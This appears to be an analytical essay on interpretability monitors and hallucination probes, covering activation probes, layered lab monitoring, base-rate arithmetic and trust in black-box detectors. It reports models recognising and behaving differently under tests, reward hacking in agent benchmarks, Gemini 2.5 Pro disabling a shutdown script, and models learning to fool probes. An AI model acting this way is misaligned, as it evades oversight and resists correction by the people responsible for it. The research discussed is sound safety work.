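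Their main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed to know which vector to subtract, but not how the model recognised a test.

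Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, explains that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

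### Monitors that read internal states

Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that such methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, though they can catch problems that other monitors miss. That caution seems justified, given how often natural language autoencoders invent details. It also suggests the goal Amodei set for 2027 is still some way off.

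OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, presumably because they require little enough compute to run on all of the traffic. They are followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the findings. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

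The UK government's AI Security Institute is less confident about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

The interpretability company Goodfire gives more detail about a related kind of probe in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by exploiting a bug or copying a memorised solution. The researchers found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks for agents. They built their probes from simple synthetic examples of code, computing a direction from the difference between average activations, much as Lee and colleagues did for hallucination. They report that the probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed and worked well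 beyond their training data.

To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a network that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Since the direction came from code, its activation on these passages suggests it represents something fairly general about gaming a measure.

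But neither passage is an instance of cheating by the model that reads it. The direction may respond to the topic of cheating. If so, the probe could also go off when a model mentions hidden tests only to say it will ignore them. The claim that models "know" they are reward hacking therefore needs more support than these passages provide.

Even if probes detect reward hacking well, they may not detect hallucinations as well. To exploit a bug deliberately, a model has to compute how to exploit it, so its hidden states must contain something about the exploit. But a model can wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital just because it strongly associates Sydney with Australia, and its hidden states need not mark the answer as false.

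### How much a flag changes the odds

Suppose a company runs a hallucination probe on 10,000 answers, 5% of which are wrong. The probe flags 90% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the correct ones (its specificity). It catches 450 of the 500 errors, but also flags 950 of the 9,500 correct answers. Only 450 of its 1,400 flags (about 32%) are right. Of the 8,600 answers it doesn't flag, 50 (about 0.6%) are wrong.

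In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{(1-s)\pi}{(1-s)\pi + c(1-\pi)}$$

These formulas assume that the probe is as sensitive in use as it was in testing. Suppose half of the errors are of a kind that the probe flags no more often than correct answers, as might happen with associated hallucinations. The probe still catches 225 of the 250 ordinary errors, but only 25 of the other 250. The table shows how the results depend on the share of errors that are harder to detect.

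| Share of errors that are of the harder kind | Errors caught, out of 500 | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Half | 250 | 21% | 2.8% |
| All | 50 | 5% | 5.0% |

Between the first row and the second, the share of flags that are correct falls by about a third, but the error rate among unflagged answers rises almost fivefold. A flag is still a reason to check an answer, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the test results suggested. Most users would rely on the absence of a flag, because they see far more unflagged answers than flagged ones.

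Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, has made a similar point about searching for misaligned models. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

A second layer of checking doesn't fix this if it covers only flagged answers. A perfect reviewer who checked every flagged answer would clear all 950 false alarms, but the 250 missed errors in the second row would still reach users. A probe used as a first filter should therefore have a low threshold for flagging answers, since later layers can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

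A detector's results can also vary greatly with the error rate in the data. If half of the cases are positive, the lowest share in Goodfire's results, 90% of the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity are correct. If 96% are positive, the highest share, more than 99% of its flags are correct, but about 73% of the cases it passes are also positive. Neither result would help much in predicting its performance on a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time.

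### The argument for relying on test results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London uses this example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that doctors often have good reason to rely on treatments they can't explain. In his view, careful evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate should usually matter more than an explanation of how it reaches its conclusions.

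Durán and Formanek give a more general version of this argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is mainly about computer simulations. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people can be justified in trusting the results of a computation they can't follow, as long as the process gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking and validating the method, testing whether its results hold when the assumptions change, its record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

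This is a demanding standard for hallucination probes. Many published probes do well on new answers from the dataset they were trained on, but lose much of their accuracy when the questions change. Someone who accepts Durán and Formanek's position could easily conclude that these probes don't yet deserve trust for general use.

A practical reason to accept reliability as enough for trust is that a full explanation may never be available. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't see a realistic way to understand enough of the details to give the robust guarantees some people want. If trust required that understanding, nobody could justifiably trust a language model with anything.

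### What test results leave out

A company may replace its language model several times a year, and its users may start asking different kinds of questions at any time. After each change, a detector's old test results are weaker evidence, and someone who doesn't know how the detector works has little idea how much weaker. Conclusions from a drug trial, by contrast, usually last, because they are about patients like those who took part, and human bodies change little from one decade to the next.

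The familiarity probe shows why this matters. Its high accuracy on one mixture of questions did not indicate that it would do no better than guessing on another. But someone who knew that the probe detected familiarity could have predicted that it would miss "Sydney" before seeing any errors about familiar subjects.

Amodei makes a similar argument about the models themselves. He writes that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on possible errors. He adds that the law sometimes requires an explanation, as with mortgage decisions. But a probe's score wouldn't meet such a requirement just because it is computed from the model's internal states.

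The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to building a model that nobody can follow and then using a second method to explain it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. For decisions such as whether to release someone on bail, she recommends models simple enough for people to follow directly.

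Her warning about after-the-fact explanations applies closely to verbal descriptions of activations. Her remedy is harder to apply, since nobody has built a general-purpose chat assistant whose workings people can follow. A hallucination detector could be simple enough to follow if, for example, it used one readable feature. But classifiers that used the lookback ratio, which is readable, did little better than guessing when the dataset changed. Knowing what a detector measures helps people predict its failures only if they also know how that measurement relates to the errors.

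### Whether explanations make detectors more reliable

People who favour test results can reply that a plausible mechanism is often a poor guide. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when a large trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died. Existing explanations of hallucination are also incomplete, and a company that relied too heavily on one could stop looking for errors that the explanation leaves out.

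The evidence on whether understanding a model's internal states helps with new data is mixed. The DeepMind team's readable features didn't generally make probes more robust, but Huang and colleagues predicted errors on changed questions better when they used states with a known causal role. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a sparse autoencoder can produce a feature that has a sensible label without showing how the model uses that feature.

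Even a partial explanation can help a company decide what to test. For example, the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals predicts errors about people whose names the model recognises but whose work it can't recall. A company could write a few hundred questions about such people and measure how many errors its probe catches. If the account is wrong, the company loses only the time it spent on the test.

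An explanation also doesn't have to come from internal states. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model was told that asking for the next problem would cause it to shut down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

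That is a causal test of an explanation, even though it used only text. The same approach could work for some hallucinations. If a model gives an outdated interest rate, researchers can put the current figure in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This could help distinguish missing information from a failure to use it, though it wouldn't show which part of the network was responsible.

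Some researchers worry that judging interpretability by its immediate usefulness will leave models poorly understood. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research will survive if it beats black-box methods, whether or not it produces understanding. The post says researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the measured result.

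Nanda and colleagues answer part of this objection by allowing tasks that test understanding itself. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. For hallucination, a comparable test would be to predict which questions a model will get wrong and what false answers it will give. A detector could predict which questions the model will get wrong without anyone understanding the errors, but predicting the false answers would be hard without some knowledge of how they arise.

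### How far random checks can replace an explanation

A company can sometimes find errors its probe misses by checking a random sample of unflagged answers against reliable sources. In a sample of 500, it should find about 3 errors if the true error rate is 0.6% and about 14 if it is 2.8%. A sample of that size is enough to reveal most failures as serious as the one in the second row of the table, even if the company has no theory of what causes them.

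When errors are fairly common and easy to verify, this answers much of the case for requiring an explanation. It works less well for rare errors. If a kind of error occurs once in every 10,000 unflagged answers, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. A service that produced 10 million unflagged answers a day would still make about 1,000 of them daily.

Random checks also reveal a failure only after it has started, and they depend on someone being able to find the right answer. That delay may be acceptable in a trivia app, but in a system that suggests drug doses, a few serious mistakes may do too much harm before the checks find them. The argument for requiring an explanation of the mechanism is therefore strongest where errors are rare, harmful or hard to verify. Even there, current explanations don't provide the missing assurance, so the argument supports limiting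 what the system may do until the evidence improves.

### What a company would need to report

A single AUROC leaves out most of what a user needs to know. A company that asks people to rely on a hallucination probe should report how often the probe catches each important type of error, including false answers about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, mistakes in calculation and claims that a supplied document doesn't support. An overall detection rate of 80% could mean that the probe catches 80% of every type, or nearly all of the easy errors and almost none of the rest.

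The company should test the probe on answers that its deployed model writes freely to the kinds of questions users ask. Using answers supplied to the model instead can make a probe look far more accurate than it is. A good score on freely written answers can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions can score well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The company should also say who labelled the answers and by what rule, because a detector that looks accurate when the labels come from text matching may look worse when people check the facts.

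Users also need to know how a detector performs at the threshold in use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different problem. Its system asks Claude after each response to judge whether the conversation was harmful. Claude writes its verdict as text, so the system isn't a probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

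Those figures are more informative than an AUROC, but the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't lower it. Readers also can't tell from these figures what share of the flags are right, because that depends on how common harmful conversations are. A company reporting on a hallucination probe should therefore give its best estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, along with the results of random checks on unflagged answers.

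All of these measurements need repeating after each model update, because a probe's weights fit the internal states of one particular model. Suppose an update to the model in the earlier toy example swaps the second and third numbers in every hidden state and changes the later layers to match. The model's answers stay the same, but the state after "Sydney" changes from $(0.9, -0.2, 0.8)$ to $(0.9, 0.8, -0.2)$, and the old probe's score falls from 0.83 to 0.29. Its score for "Canberra" rises from 0.14 to 0.88, so the probe now flags the correct answer and passes the false one.

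In practice, a small amount of extra training may leave most of the probe's accuracy intact. But an update can change which errors the model makes. Suppose it teaches the model to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects but doesn't correct its false associations. The model will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will come from false associations, which the probe misses. The probe could then become nearly useless, even though the model is more accurate and the probe works as it did before.

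Training a model to score well on a probe can also make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to produce internal states that score well without giving fewer false answers.
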